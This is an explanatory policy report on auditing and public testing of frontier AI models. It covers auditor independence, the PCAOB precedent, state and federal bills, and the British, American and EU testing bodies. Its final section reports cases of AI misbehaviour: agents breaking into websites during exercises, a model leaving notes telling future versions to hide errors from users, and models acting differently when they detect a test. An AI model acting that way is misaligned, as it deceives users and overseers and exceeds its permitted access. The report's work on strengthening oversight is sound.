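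Brundage and colleagues want AAL-1 to be the minimum for frontier AI and the leading companies to move up to AAL-2 soon. They concede that some professions would not call an AAL-1 engagement an audit. Calling it one could therefore mislead the public. Financial auditors have long complained of an "expectations gap", in which the public believes that a clean audit rules out fraud when the auditor has promised much less. A headline such as "AI model passed its audit" would create the same gap, because few readers would look up the level.

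Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the top two levels several million dollars a year. Any of these is a small expense for a company that spends billions a year on AI. Scarce staff and immature methods limit audits more than money does. In January 2026, they thought that AAL-2 would be ready by the middle of the year, and that AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in early and late 2027, respectively, if investment began soon.

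### Keeping the auditor independent

Under the proposal, the lead auditor may not own shares in the company it audits, and everyone else on the team must disclose theirs. A complete ban would exclude many of the best-qualified people, because AI experts often hold shares in private companies and cannot sell them quickly.

A limit on income from any single client is harder to apply. Other professions treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An evaluator whose only clients were six frontier developers paying equal fees would get about 17% of its income from each, so a specialist could work for every large developer in the United States and still exceed both limits. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or auditors with other lines of business.

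The independence requirements become stricter at higher assurance levels. At AAL-1, the auditor mainly discloses its conflicts of interest. AAL-2 adds cooling-off periods and requires a spread of clients, and AAL-3 requires the auditor's money to come from someone other than the company. One could argue for the opposite order, because an AAL-1 auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust and has little evidence to contradict a lenient interpretation, so readers of its report depend more on its willingness to challenge the company. But the stricter rules would be harder to impose on the short, cheap audits that a new industry can manage first. Brundage and colleagues want alternatives to payment by the client explored urgently, with progress by the end of 2026, and the experiments described in a later section suggest that this urgency is justified.

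Other safeguards deal with the audit itself. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst about what it would have found. The company may correct factual errors in a draft and respond to its conclusions, but the auditor records any changes the company requests so readers can see whether pressure changed the result.

Brundage and colleagues propose that a non-profit "auditor of auditors" supervise the private auditors. Government would have the final say over its standards, and the body could inspect audits, fine auditors and withdraw their accreditation. It could inspect an audit by, for example, giving a second auditor the same access and checking whether it reaches the same conclusions. As a private organisation, the body could pay more than a government department, which it would need to do to hire people capable of criticising the auditors. Many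 of its board members would come from outside both AI and auditing to prevent capture by the industry, and several governments might share the power to appoint and remove the board so that no single government could capture it. The proposal is modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises the auditors of listed American companies.

### Enron and the accounting board

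Congress created the PCAOB in response to a failed audit. Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts in partnerships that it kept off its books. Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, had approved the accounts. Enron had paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. Andersen staff destroyed documents about Enron as investigators began examining the company, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, but by then Andersen had lost its clients and nearly all its staff.

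Brundage and colleagues cite Enron as an example of what happens when auditors get most of their revenue from a few large clients, but Enron supplied less than 1% of the worldwide revenue of its auditor, Andersen. By DeAngelo's reasoning, a firm with so many other clients should have had strong reason to report the problem. But the Houston partners who handled the account depended on Enron far more than the firm did, and they had little reason to expect exposure. Until then the big accounting firms had reviewed one another's work, and Deloitte gave Andersen a clean report, which Andersen announced within weeks of Enron's bankruptcy.

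The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002 ended this system for the auditors of listed companies. It created the PCAOB, a private non-profit corporation under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial-markets regulator. Only two of the PCAOB's five members may be professional accountants. Its money comes from compulsory fees, mostly on listed companies, so no audit firm can punish it by withholding payment. It inspects the largest audit firms every year and the rest at least once every three years, and it can fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies. The act also banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to audit clients, and moved the choice of auditor from managers to a committee of the company's board, though the company still pays the auditor.

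The inspections seem to have made audits better. In 2010 the PCAOB's inspectors looked at 309 audits in which large American firms had judged a client's internal controls, the procedures meant to prevent errors and fraud in its accounts. In 46 of them, or 15%, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. To see how firms responded to such criticism, DeFond and Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, compared changes over time across audit firms, so that a firm which had always been strict could not distort the result. When inspectors found more faults in a firm's audits of controls, the firm went on to issue more adverse opinions to clients whose accounts later proved to be wrong, which suggests that it had become more accurate and not just more cautious. Its fees also rose, as they would if it were doing more work.

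*Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux 2016) compared foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, some of whom American inspectors could not inspect because foreign governments refused them access. Auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings. The result held for audit firms that were merely open to inspection, so the threat of inspection seems to have had an effect of its own. However, countries that keep inspectors out may differ from others in ways that also affect audits, and the study could not observe audit quality directly.

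PCAOB staff reported serious deficiencies in 34% of the audits they inspected in 2021, 40% in 2022, 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Inspectors deliberately choose many of the riskier audits, so these figures overstate the problem, but poor audits were plainly not rare even after twenty years of inspections. By law, inspectors' criticisms of an audit firm's quality control system stay secret unless the firm fails to fix the problems within a year. Some PCAOB staff also compromised their independence by leaking inspection plans to the accounting firm KPMG.

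The PCAOB's structure protected it fairly well from the firms it inspects but gave it little protection from politicians. In 2010 the Supreme Court ruled that the SEC must be able to dismiss board members at will, and the SEC replaced the chair in 2021 and again in 2025. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the board and give its work to the SEC, though the Senate dropped the provision. The board still inspects auditors, but for 2026 the SEC cut its budget by about 9% and its chair's salary by roughly half. The high pay that was supposed to be an advantage of the private form turned out to be an easy target. This history supports the idea of several governments sharing control of an AI body, though nobody has explained why the government that hosts most of the developers would agree to it.

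### Regulators that compete

Under the accounting model, one public body decides how auditors should work. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, would leave much more to private firms. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they propose that government set the outcomes it wants, such as a limit on accidents of a certain kind, and license private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The regulators would write their own detailed rules and compete for clients. For example, one might monitor the records of a developer's AI agents around the clock, and another might require proof that certain safeguards could not be switched off.

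Unlike ordinary auditors, these private regulators would write the standards as well as check whether firms meet them. Hadfield and Clark hope that competition will push regulators to find cheaper and better ways of making AI safe, much as it pushes other firms to improve their products. A government department has no such incentive, and the technology may change before the department finishes writing a detailed rule.

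The fear is that private regulators will compete by being lenient. Suppose two of them charge the same fee, but one typically delays a launch by a month and the other by a week. A developer in a hurry will choose the second, and the first will have to relax its rules or lose clients. Hadfield and Clark rely on the licence to prevent this. The government would check whether each regulator's clients were achieving the required outcomes, and a regulator whose clients fell short could lose its licence and its business.

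This remedy works only if the government can tell when a regulator is failing. That is easy for common accidents, because a lax regulator's clients will soon have more of them. But the worst outcomes in AI would be rare. Suppose the clients of a strict regulator face a 0.5% chance of catastrophe each year and those of a lax one face 2%. After five years, the lax regulator would still have a 90% chance of having had no catastrophe among its clients, against about 98% for the strict one. A government that waited for a catastrophe would usually find out too late which regulators were lax, so it would have to judge them on something else, such as near misses or repeated tests.

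How government pays private regulators also matters. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) presents a mathematical model of a market for private regulators. If government pays them only for catching unsafe behaviour, AI developers in the model learn to behave just well enough to avoid being caught at the regulators' current level of effort, and regulators then have little reason to develop better tests. The paper recommends paying regulators by default and withholding the money when government finds that they missed something they should have caught. This result is theoretical, and the scheme still needs a government able to find what regulators missed.

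The threat of losing a licence must also be believable. Andersen's collapse left four big accounting firms. When KPMG admitted in 2005 to selling illegal tax shelters, American prosecutors chose not to put the firm on trial, partly for fear of leaving large companies with only three firms to choose from. A few dozen organisations evaluate AI worldwide, and fewer can audit a whole company, so a government would face the same problem from the start. If only two licensed regulators understood a developer's systems, each could be fairly sure of keeping its licence.

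### Illinois requires audits

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, usually called SB 315, on 6 July 2026. Advocates had wanted similar requirements in California's and New York's earlier frontier AI laws, but according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, the final laws did not include them.

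The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* is aimed at catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as the model giving expert help with a biological weapon. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the act's definitions and thresholds closely follow those in California's and New York's laws.

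From 1 January 2028, each frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year must hire an independent third party to check its compliance annually. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that most of the act takes effect a year earlier, which gives developers time to prepare. Auditors also need the time, because few have ever examined a whole AI company.

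Under Illinois SB 315, the developer chooses and hires the auditor, and so pays for the work. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report, and send them to the state's emergency-management agency and its attorney general. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, according to Carahsoft's *Illinois Policy SB 315* (2026), a summary by a company that sells technology to governments. A rule against owning shares does little to reduce the auditor's interest in keeping the developer as a client, because the developer could still dismiss the auditor.

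Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that only the attorney general can enforce the act, with a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company that barely meets the revenue threshold, the maximum first penalty would be 0.2% of a year's revenue. A fine might cost a larger developer less than a delayed launch, though the developer would also have to consider the publicity.

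Compliance audits are also limited by the standards they use. Brundage and colleagues observe that existing regulations contain few substantive safety standards and generally just require a company to have some kind of safety policy. An auditor could therefore accurately report that a developer had fully complied with its policy, even if the policy required very little.

### California vets the auditors

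California, by contrast, will decide which auditors are competent but does not require any developer to hire one. On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and a related bill, AB 1405. SB 813 (text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", or IVOs. An applicant must show that it has qualified staff and explain the tests and methods it proposes to use. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending or removing IVOs, taking account of failings such as conflicts of interest, misleading audit reports and poor cybersecurity.

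The act expressly allows an IVO to be paid "reasonable market rates" by the company it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The company would normally choose the IVO too, since the scheme is voluntary. An IVO must not depend on the company for its management or operations, and must report every year on its methods and on any change in its funding that is relevant to its independence.

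The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), which analyzes the bill's January text, describes a more ambitious version that would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety. It also names Fathom, the non-profit that promotes private verification bodies, as the source of the bill. The signed version drops the commission and requires the agency to convene working groups, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency may need the engineers' knowledge, but including them also gives the companies an early say in who will be allowed to judge them.

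A developer might volunteer for an audit to reassure customers, and the audit might also help it in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the state's standards counts as relevant evidence but does not decide the case. This seems sensible, because if a clean report decided the case, developers would have a strong reason to look for an auditor who would give them one.

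AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. Like SB 813, it regulates auditors. Illinois and California have each enacted about half of the accounting model, and an Illinois developer could fill the gap by choosing an auditor California has approved.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would combine the two halves. It covers developers that train a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and adds duties as they grow. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the previous three years. The thresholds for a "very large" developer are $5 billion and $10 billion.

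Every large developer would have to hire a third party each year to audit whether it had followed its own safety framework. The developer would choose and pay the auditor, but neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the payment could not depend on the findings. The auditor would need proven competence, including experience with experts in frontier model safety. It would have access to any records, staff and systems it reasonably needed, though the developer could stop it from copying documents or even taking notes. The lead auditor would sign the report, and the developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days.

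Very large developers would also have to retain an IVO with a federal licence. The IVO would judge whether the developer's safety framework was good enough, which a compliance audit does not assess, and it would cover models used only internally by the developer. It would report at least every six months, and within seven days if it decided that an earlier favourable finding no longer held. An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could order extra assessments at any time, including backchecks to reproduce an IVO's results.

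The bill addresses several problems that evaluators had with OpenAI's terms. The IVO would send its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer could not soften it first. The developer could redact the public version to protect trade secrets or security, but the Under Secretary could read the original and decide whether a redaction went too far. If an IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend work on the model.

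As in a regulatory market, each IVO would propose its own methods, and government would set the outcome. The required outcome, that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, is rather vague, and two competent assessors could easily disagree about whether a model meets it. An IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified failed this test, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This is close to what Bova, Di Stefano and Han recommend, because it punishes an IVO for missing problems and protects one that reports them.

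Another provision would weaken an IVO's incentive to be honest. A licensed IVO would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, unless victims could prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. There is a good reason for this immunity, since no small evaluator could survive a claim for billions of dollars and the best ones might refuse the most dangerous work. But it would lower *L*. In the earlier example, honesty was cheaper for an auditor with a 20% chance of exposure because exposure would cost it $60 million in damages and lost business. If $30 million of that were damages and the law removed them, silence would cost an expected $6 million and honesty $9 million. The threat of losing its licence would have to make up the difference, so the IVO could still have a reason to keep quiet if the government were reluctant to revoke licences.

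A developer would choose its own IVO from those with a license. The bill doesn't specify who would pay the IVO, and it leaves the rules on conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary. If the developer paid, as the bill's word "retain" suggests, this would fall short of AAL-3 in one important respect, although the IVO's access would come close to that level. The Government Accountability Office, the auditing arm of Congress, would have to report to Congress each year on whether IVOs were independent of the industry.

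Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with co-sponsors from both parties. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists its referral to two House committees and no further action as of early September. According to his office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, the bill would replace "a patchwork of state regulations" with a uniform national standard for transparency, auditing and reporting. If Congress passed it in that form before 2028, it could displace the Illinois audit requirement before any developer had been audited.

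## Testing and inspection by public bodies

Illinois, California and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act all leave the checking to private firms, and the developer usually chooses the firm. A government could instead have its own scientists test the models and its own inspectors question the staff. Britain, the United States and the European Union all have public bodies that test AI models or can order tests, but of these only the EU's has legal power to demand access.

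### Why government might do it better

A developer cannot dismiss a government agency, so *d*, the chance of dismissal in the earlier calculation, is zero. Even a small chance of exposure is then reason enough for the agency to report a problem. The agency's officials might still hope for jobs at the developer, but the agency doesn't depend on the developer's fees.

Legal power matters as much as money. METR had no legal right of access, so OpenAI could answer its broad proposal with a narrower assessment. An inspector with statutory powers would set the scope, and a developer that objected would have to persuade a court. The law can also make it a crime to mislead an inspector, whereas a developer that misleads a contractor may risk little more than a contract dispute.

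Governments also know things that private evaluators don't. Whether a model gives serious help with a biological or nuclear weapon depends on whether it helps with the steps where people trying to make one fail. Some knowledge of these steps comes from intelligence work and is secret. Without it, an evaluator may test the model on the wrong steps and wrongly conclude that it is harmless. Officials with security clearances can use this knowledge in tests and keep the results secret.

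An evaluator can estimate the chance that a model will help a terrorist, but has no authority to decide whether that risk is acceptable. British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argue in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that this decision must rest with a government that answers to Parliament. Unlike auditors, ministers can be voted out if they set the limit badly.

### What nine other regimes do

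Other industries have also had to choose between public and private checking. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine auditing regimes, eight American and one European. They selected sectors that governments class as critical infrastructure and that have especially fast innovation, judged by patents, then picked a typical product or security system within each. The nine regimes cover aircraft, radio devices, medical software, company accounts, financial securities, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors.

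Stein and colleagues scored each regime on conditions that might explain who does the auditing. For example, they judged how well an industry understands its risks partly by the share of its technical standards that were still being drafted. Public bodies did more of the auditing where an accident could badly hurt outsiders, where the risks were poorly understood, where a firm's claims were expensive to verify and where the evidence was sensitive. They also did more where a few firms dominated the market, perhaps because a small agency can keep up with a few firms. In aviation, officials help to write the tests, collect the evidence and judge it. Radio devices are too numerous for that and do less harm when they fail, so private bodies test them and the government checks those bodies.

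For AI, Stein and colleagues recommend splitting the work between public bodies and private auditors. Public bodies, or experts they appoint, should run the tests that concern critical risks and require access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors under public supervision could check governance and most security, and run standard sets of questions. Brundage and colleagues also want a mixed system, but they would let private auditors do the most sensitive work, with access to the full inner workings of every model at their higher assurance levels.

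The comparison is weaker evidence for either side than it first appears. On a scale from 1 to 3, averaged over all the conditions, accounting scores 1.43, aviation 2.43 and nuclear cybersecurity 2.66. Stein and colleagues give advanced AI a range of 1.7 to 2.86. At the bottom of that range, AI would rank below six of the nine regimes, and at the top, above all of them. Someone who thinks the dangers of AI are exaggerated could therefore use the same method to argue for private auditors.

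Stein and colleagues also estimated how many people a public body would need. For each of seven regimes, they took the number of auditing staff at the responsible American agency and scaled it to the size of the American generative AI industry, which was $25 billion in 2024.

| Regime | Auditing staff at the agency | Scaled to the AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
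| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Power-grid cybersecurity | Under 30 | 250–400 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Securities | 30 | Under 30 |
| Accounting, radio devices | Under 30 each | Under 30 each |

They conclude that the United States would need hundreds of auditors if AI remains as critical and concentrated as it seemed, with up to a dozen people collecting evidence on a single threat. They call these figures rough first approximations, and the scaling is hard to trust because it scales 40 nuclear specialists up to as many as 2,000 and 1,200 medical-device staff down to as few as 100. The number of auditors needed probably depends more on the number of models and developers than on the industry's revenue.

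The study describes who audits whom but does not measure whether the audits work. Aviation regulators are heavily involved in every stage, yet the US Federal Aviation Administration left much of the certification of Boeing's 737 MAX to Boeing employees. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An agency with all the legal powers it needs can still delegate the work because it lacks the staff.

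### Britain's institute depends on goodwill

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in November 2023, is the best-funded public body of its kind. Britain's AI minister told Parliament in a written answer that AISI had tested more than 30 models by April 2026 (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release and with bringing top technical people into government despite paying less than private firms. Lower pay is a handicap, but it hasn't prevented Britain from building a competent institute. Interesting work and early access to new models may partly make up for the lower salaries.

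AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, and developers have refused to do so. Leading companies agreed at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit to give governments early access, but Rowe reported in *MPs on AI* that AISI could not get some developers' models in the following year. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the next government to name any developer that had refused and to publish the developer's reasons.

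In September 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until American agencies had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. Anthropic appears to have complied. It did not share Claude Mythos 5.1, saying that only a set of American organisations could use it. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release and still had early access to other leading models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that access resumed after 17 days. On 12 October the British government confirmed in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, following work with developers and the US government.

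The American request may have had a reasonable purpose. An official said that the White House wanted to secure American systems against the new models before sharing them with allies, and caution is clearly sensible with a model that is good at breaking into computers. But AISI's access depended on a decision in Washington that British ministers could not overrule. Seventeen days is also long enough for a developer to release a model, or use it widely inside the company, before the tests begin.

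AISI publishes research and shares its testing software, but it has no statutory right to publish what it finds about a model. Narayan told Parliament in January that the government would not give a "running commentary" on the models AISI was testing. Later in the year Andy Burnham, the prime minister, asked AISI to publish a letter briefing him on growing risks, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The decision was welcome, but a prime minister who disliked the letter could presumably have kept it private.

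Accountability to Parliament has also worked less well in practice than in theory. In September the Business and Trade Committee (2026), since renamed, complained to de Zoete that AISI had left the committee's meeting request unconfirmed for almost two months. AISI had then offered a date when the MPs would be away. A committee can at least complain publicly, which most people cannot do about a private evaluator.

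### The American center loses its voice

The American counterpart is smaller and in worse shape. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology and tests models that companies agree to share.

The US center's budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's, according to an Associated Press report in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). If each employee costs $250,000 a year, that would pay for 40 people, with nothing left for computing power, while AISI's budget would pay for about 320. Only the British figure comes close to what Stein and colleagues think a large country would need, and AISI has to buy computing power too.

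CAISSI has also lost most of what made it look independent. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has been filling in. The center stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report to it informally. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center.

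CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the US administration finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it by September. Without the framework, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has met its terms or what the government agreed to keep confidential.

The center still produces useful work. In October its partner Scale AI, a company that builds tests and training data, released a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that roughly 30 frontier models answered about half of them correctly on average. Models often recognised that a question could be dangerous and answered it anyway. A public body with its own unpublished questions can avoid testing a model on material the model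 has already seen. However, relying on a partner brings back some of the conflicts of interest that public testing was supposed to remove. Meta, which develops frontier models, bought nearly half of Scale in 2025.

### Europe has the legal power

The EU's AI Office has the legal powers that AISI and CAISI lack. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that break these rules.

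The office normally begins by requesting documents. If these don't show whether a developer has complied, the office can evaluate the model itself. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a "systemic risk" (roughly, a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models), for instance after a warning from its panel of scientists. It can demand access to the model, including the source code, through a software interface or other technical means. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the risk is serious enough, the Commission can require the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

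The Commission can also appoint outside experts, who must be independent of every AI provider, to carry out an evaluation on its behalf. The Commission selects the experts and sets their task, and the law gives them access, so the developer controls much less than it would under the Illinois act.

The act covers models that developers place on the European market, so these powers may well not extend to a model available only to selected American organisations. The AI Office, like AISI, is also part of a government with its own commercial ambitions.

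### What the European code requires

The EU relies mainly on developers for routine testing. Developers can voluntarily follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter commits signatories to having independent external evaluators test their most capable models for systemic risks, in addition to the signatories' own tests.

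A developer need not bring in outsiders in two cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been through the process. The second is when the developer searched early, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and could not find anyone qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is necessary in practice when only a few dozen organisations do this work, but it lets the developer judge who is qualified, and a developer that offered poor terms might get no suitable applicants.

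The code treats an evaluator as independent if it does not depend on the developer for its finances, operations or management, and the developer does not control its conclusions. This is stricter than California's SB 813, which expressly allows the developer to pay. But people could still disagree about when a fee becomes financial dependence. An evaluator that gets 2% of its income from a developer is hardly dependent on it and one that gets 60% plainly is, but most specialist evaluators will fall somewhere in between.

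Evaluators must also have "appropriate" access, information and time. Under the code, "appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) matches each of these phrases to a level of access in an attempt to make them concrete.

Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of access for evaluators. Under best practice, evaluators can question the model and read its answers, with minimal background information. This might be enough for a minor update. For a large jump in ability, they would expect state-of-the-art access, which includes some of the model's inner workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and substantial information about how the developer built and tested it. When a decision to release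 depends on the result, they would use the most innovative level, at which evaluators can see all of the inner workings and retrain the model to find out what it can do without its restraints.

The differences in access matter because evaluators with shallow access mostly err by underestimating what a model can do. An evaluator who can test the model only with its safeguards on may see a refusal and conclude that the model lacks the dangerous knowledge. Too little time can lead to the same error, because evaluators need time to repair tests that fail for trivial reasons. Charnock and colleagues note that AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They concede that deeper access could expose trade secrets or methods of attack, but think that secure interfaces and ordinary legal safeguards would usually be enough to prevent this.

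The three levels are an interpretation that the EU has not adopted. The code presents its standards as alternatives, so a developer could choose the least demanding one and claim to have complied. The AI Office could resolve this by stating which level it expects for each kind of release.

### A government that wants its companies to win

Tirole's model of collusion assumes that the principal, here the government, wants to know the truth and that only the supervisor might hide it. But a government that has promised to win an AI race may not want to know. It can then suppress evidence without any developer asking it to, and more effectively than a developer could, because it appoints the testing body's head, sets the body's budget and decides what it publishes.

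CAISI shows what capture could look like, though the evidence doesn't prove it. Carpenter and Moss would want signs that the industry intended the change and helped to cause it. OpenAI, the largest developer, seems to have wanted the opposite, since it had asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. Some people also think closer ties to the White House could bring the center prominence and funding. The record does show that elected leaders can silence a public tester within months, whatever their reasons.

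Britain has milder versions of the problem. Jade Leung, AISI's vice-chair, is also security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). That may help ministers understand the risks, but it also involves a senior tester in the government's plans for AI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to help build a British industry of AI evaluators. If it did, AISI would be setting standards for firms whose success it was supposed to promote. In the United States, one agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1974, when Congress split it in two because the jobs conflicted.

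### Protecting public testers

A law is the most direct remedy for refused access. British MPs proposed one in November 2026. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* says that developers of designated high-risk systems would have to give evaluators meaningful access, and that material changes to a system would trigger a new assessment. A regulator separate from AISI could pause risky training or block a release. Australia announced a similar division of labour that month, after an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health website. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) says that a new regulator would enforce the rules while Australia's AI Safety Institute supplied technical advice. Neither country had yet published a bill.

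Keeping the tester separate from the regulator can encourage developers to share information, but it makes that information harder for the regulator to use. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that AISI would lose its standing as a trusted technical body if it became a regulator. Developers probably speak more freely to people who cannot fine them. But if AISI passed its findings to a regulator that could fine them, developers would soon become just as careful with AISI.

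A British law alone would also not have solved the problem of September 2026. Parliament can require access as a condition of selling a model in Britain, but Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that the US government had earlier blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. A developer facing contradictory orders from two governments will usually obey the one where it is headquartered. Access for foreign testers therefore needs an agreement between governments as well as a statute.

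Compulsory fees on developers could fund a public agency, and Stein and colleagues would combine them with public funds. To pay 300 people $500,000 each, an agency would need $150 million a year, or $25 million from each of six large developers. The developers could easily afford this, and if the law fixed the fee, none of them could use it to threaten the agency. Britain has so far relied on public money. In October it promised AISI an extra £120 million, The Straits Times reported in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. But fees protect an agency only if politicians don't interfere with its budget. The American accounting board runs on compulsory fees, and the SEC still cut the board's budget for 2026.

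Fixed terms for leaders would make it harder to fire a director days after hiring one. The terms would need to outlast an election and allow dismissal only for misconduct. The law should also let the director publish findings without a minister's approval. In the United States, courts might strike down the limits on dismissal, because the Supreme Court has ruled that the SEC must be able to dismiss members of the accounting board at will.

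Another protection is to give several agencies overlapping powers, so that no single one can suppress a finding. Suppose there is a 30% chance that politics would keep any one agency quiet about a dangerous model. If two agencies examine the model and their failures are unrelated, the chance that both stay quiet is 9%. The drawbacks are that the agencies duplicate work and that each may assume the other is being thorough. American banks have had overlapping federal and state supervisors for decades, and a later section describes how differently the two treat the same bank. For AI, the protection would be much weaker if both agencies answered to the same president. An American agency and a European one would be harder to silence together, provided the American government let the European one examine the model.

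## Evaluators placed inside the company

Even if a public body can test every model it asks for, it may get each one only after months of training and internal use. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to let outside evaluators work in their offices, with company equipment and some of the records that employees use. No law required this, so the terms came from private negotiations.

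### Why work from inside?

METR argued in January 2025 that testing models just before release does not adequately manage their risk, because they can be dangerous before then. The attack on Hugging Face supports this. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents broke in during a cybersecurity exercise, which an evaluator waiting for the next product launch would have had no reason to examine.

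Training records can also contain evidence that a finished model doesn't show. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol had begun, during training, to leave instructions advising future versions of itself to hide errors from users. Apollo Research and OpenAI had earlier shown that models may behave differently when they detect a test. Evaluators who can read the records of training and everyday use depend less on tests that a model might detect.

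Evaluators cannot answer some questions about a company from its public models alone. In the autumn METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, using scores that included unreleased models. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. The difference is small given METR's range of 1.5 to 2.8. But Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could have seen a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. The unreleased models make that interpretation hard to defend.

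The best argument for embedding evaluators is that outsiders cannot ask for evidence they don't know exists. Suppose engineers keep an informal list of training runs they stopped because the model did something odd. An inspector with legal power to demand any document would not think to ask for the list, and the developer could truthfully say it had handed over everything requested. An evaluator working alongside the engineers might hear about the list in conversation or find it with a search. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, made a similar point about interviews with employees when she said "They tell you what you're missing" to Boise State Public Radio.

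Developers can also embed evaluators quickly. Illinois will not require audits until 2028, while Anthropic had METR staff in its offices within five weeks of promising embedded evaluators. A developer can presumably end a voluntary arrangement just as quickly.

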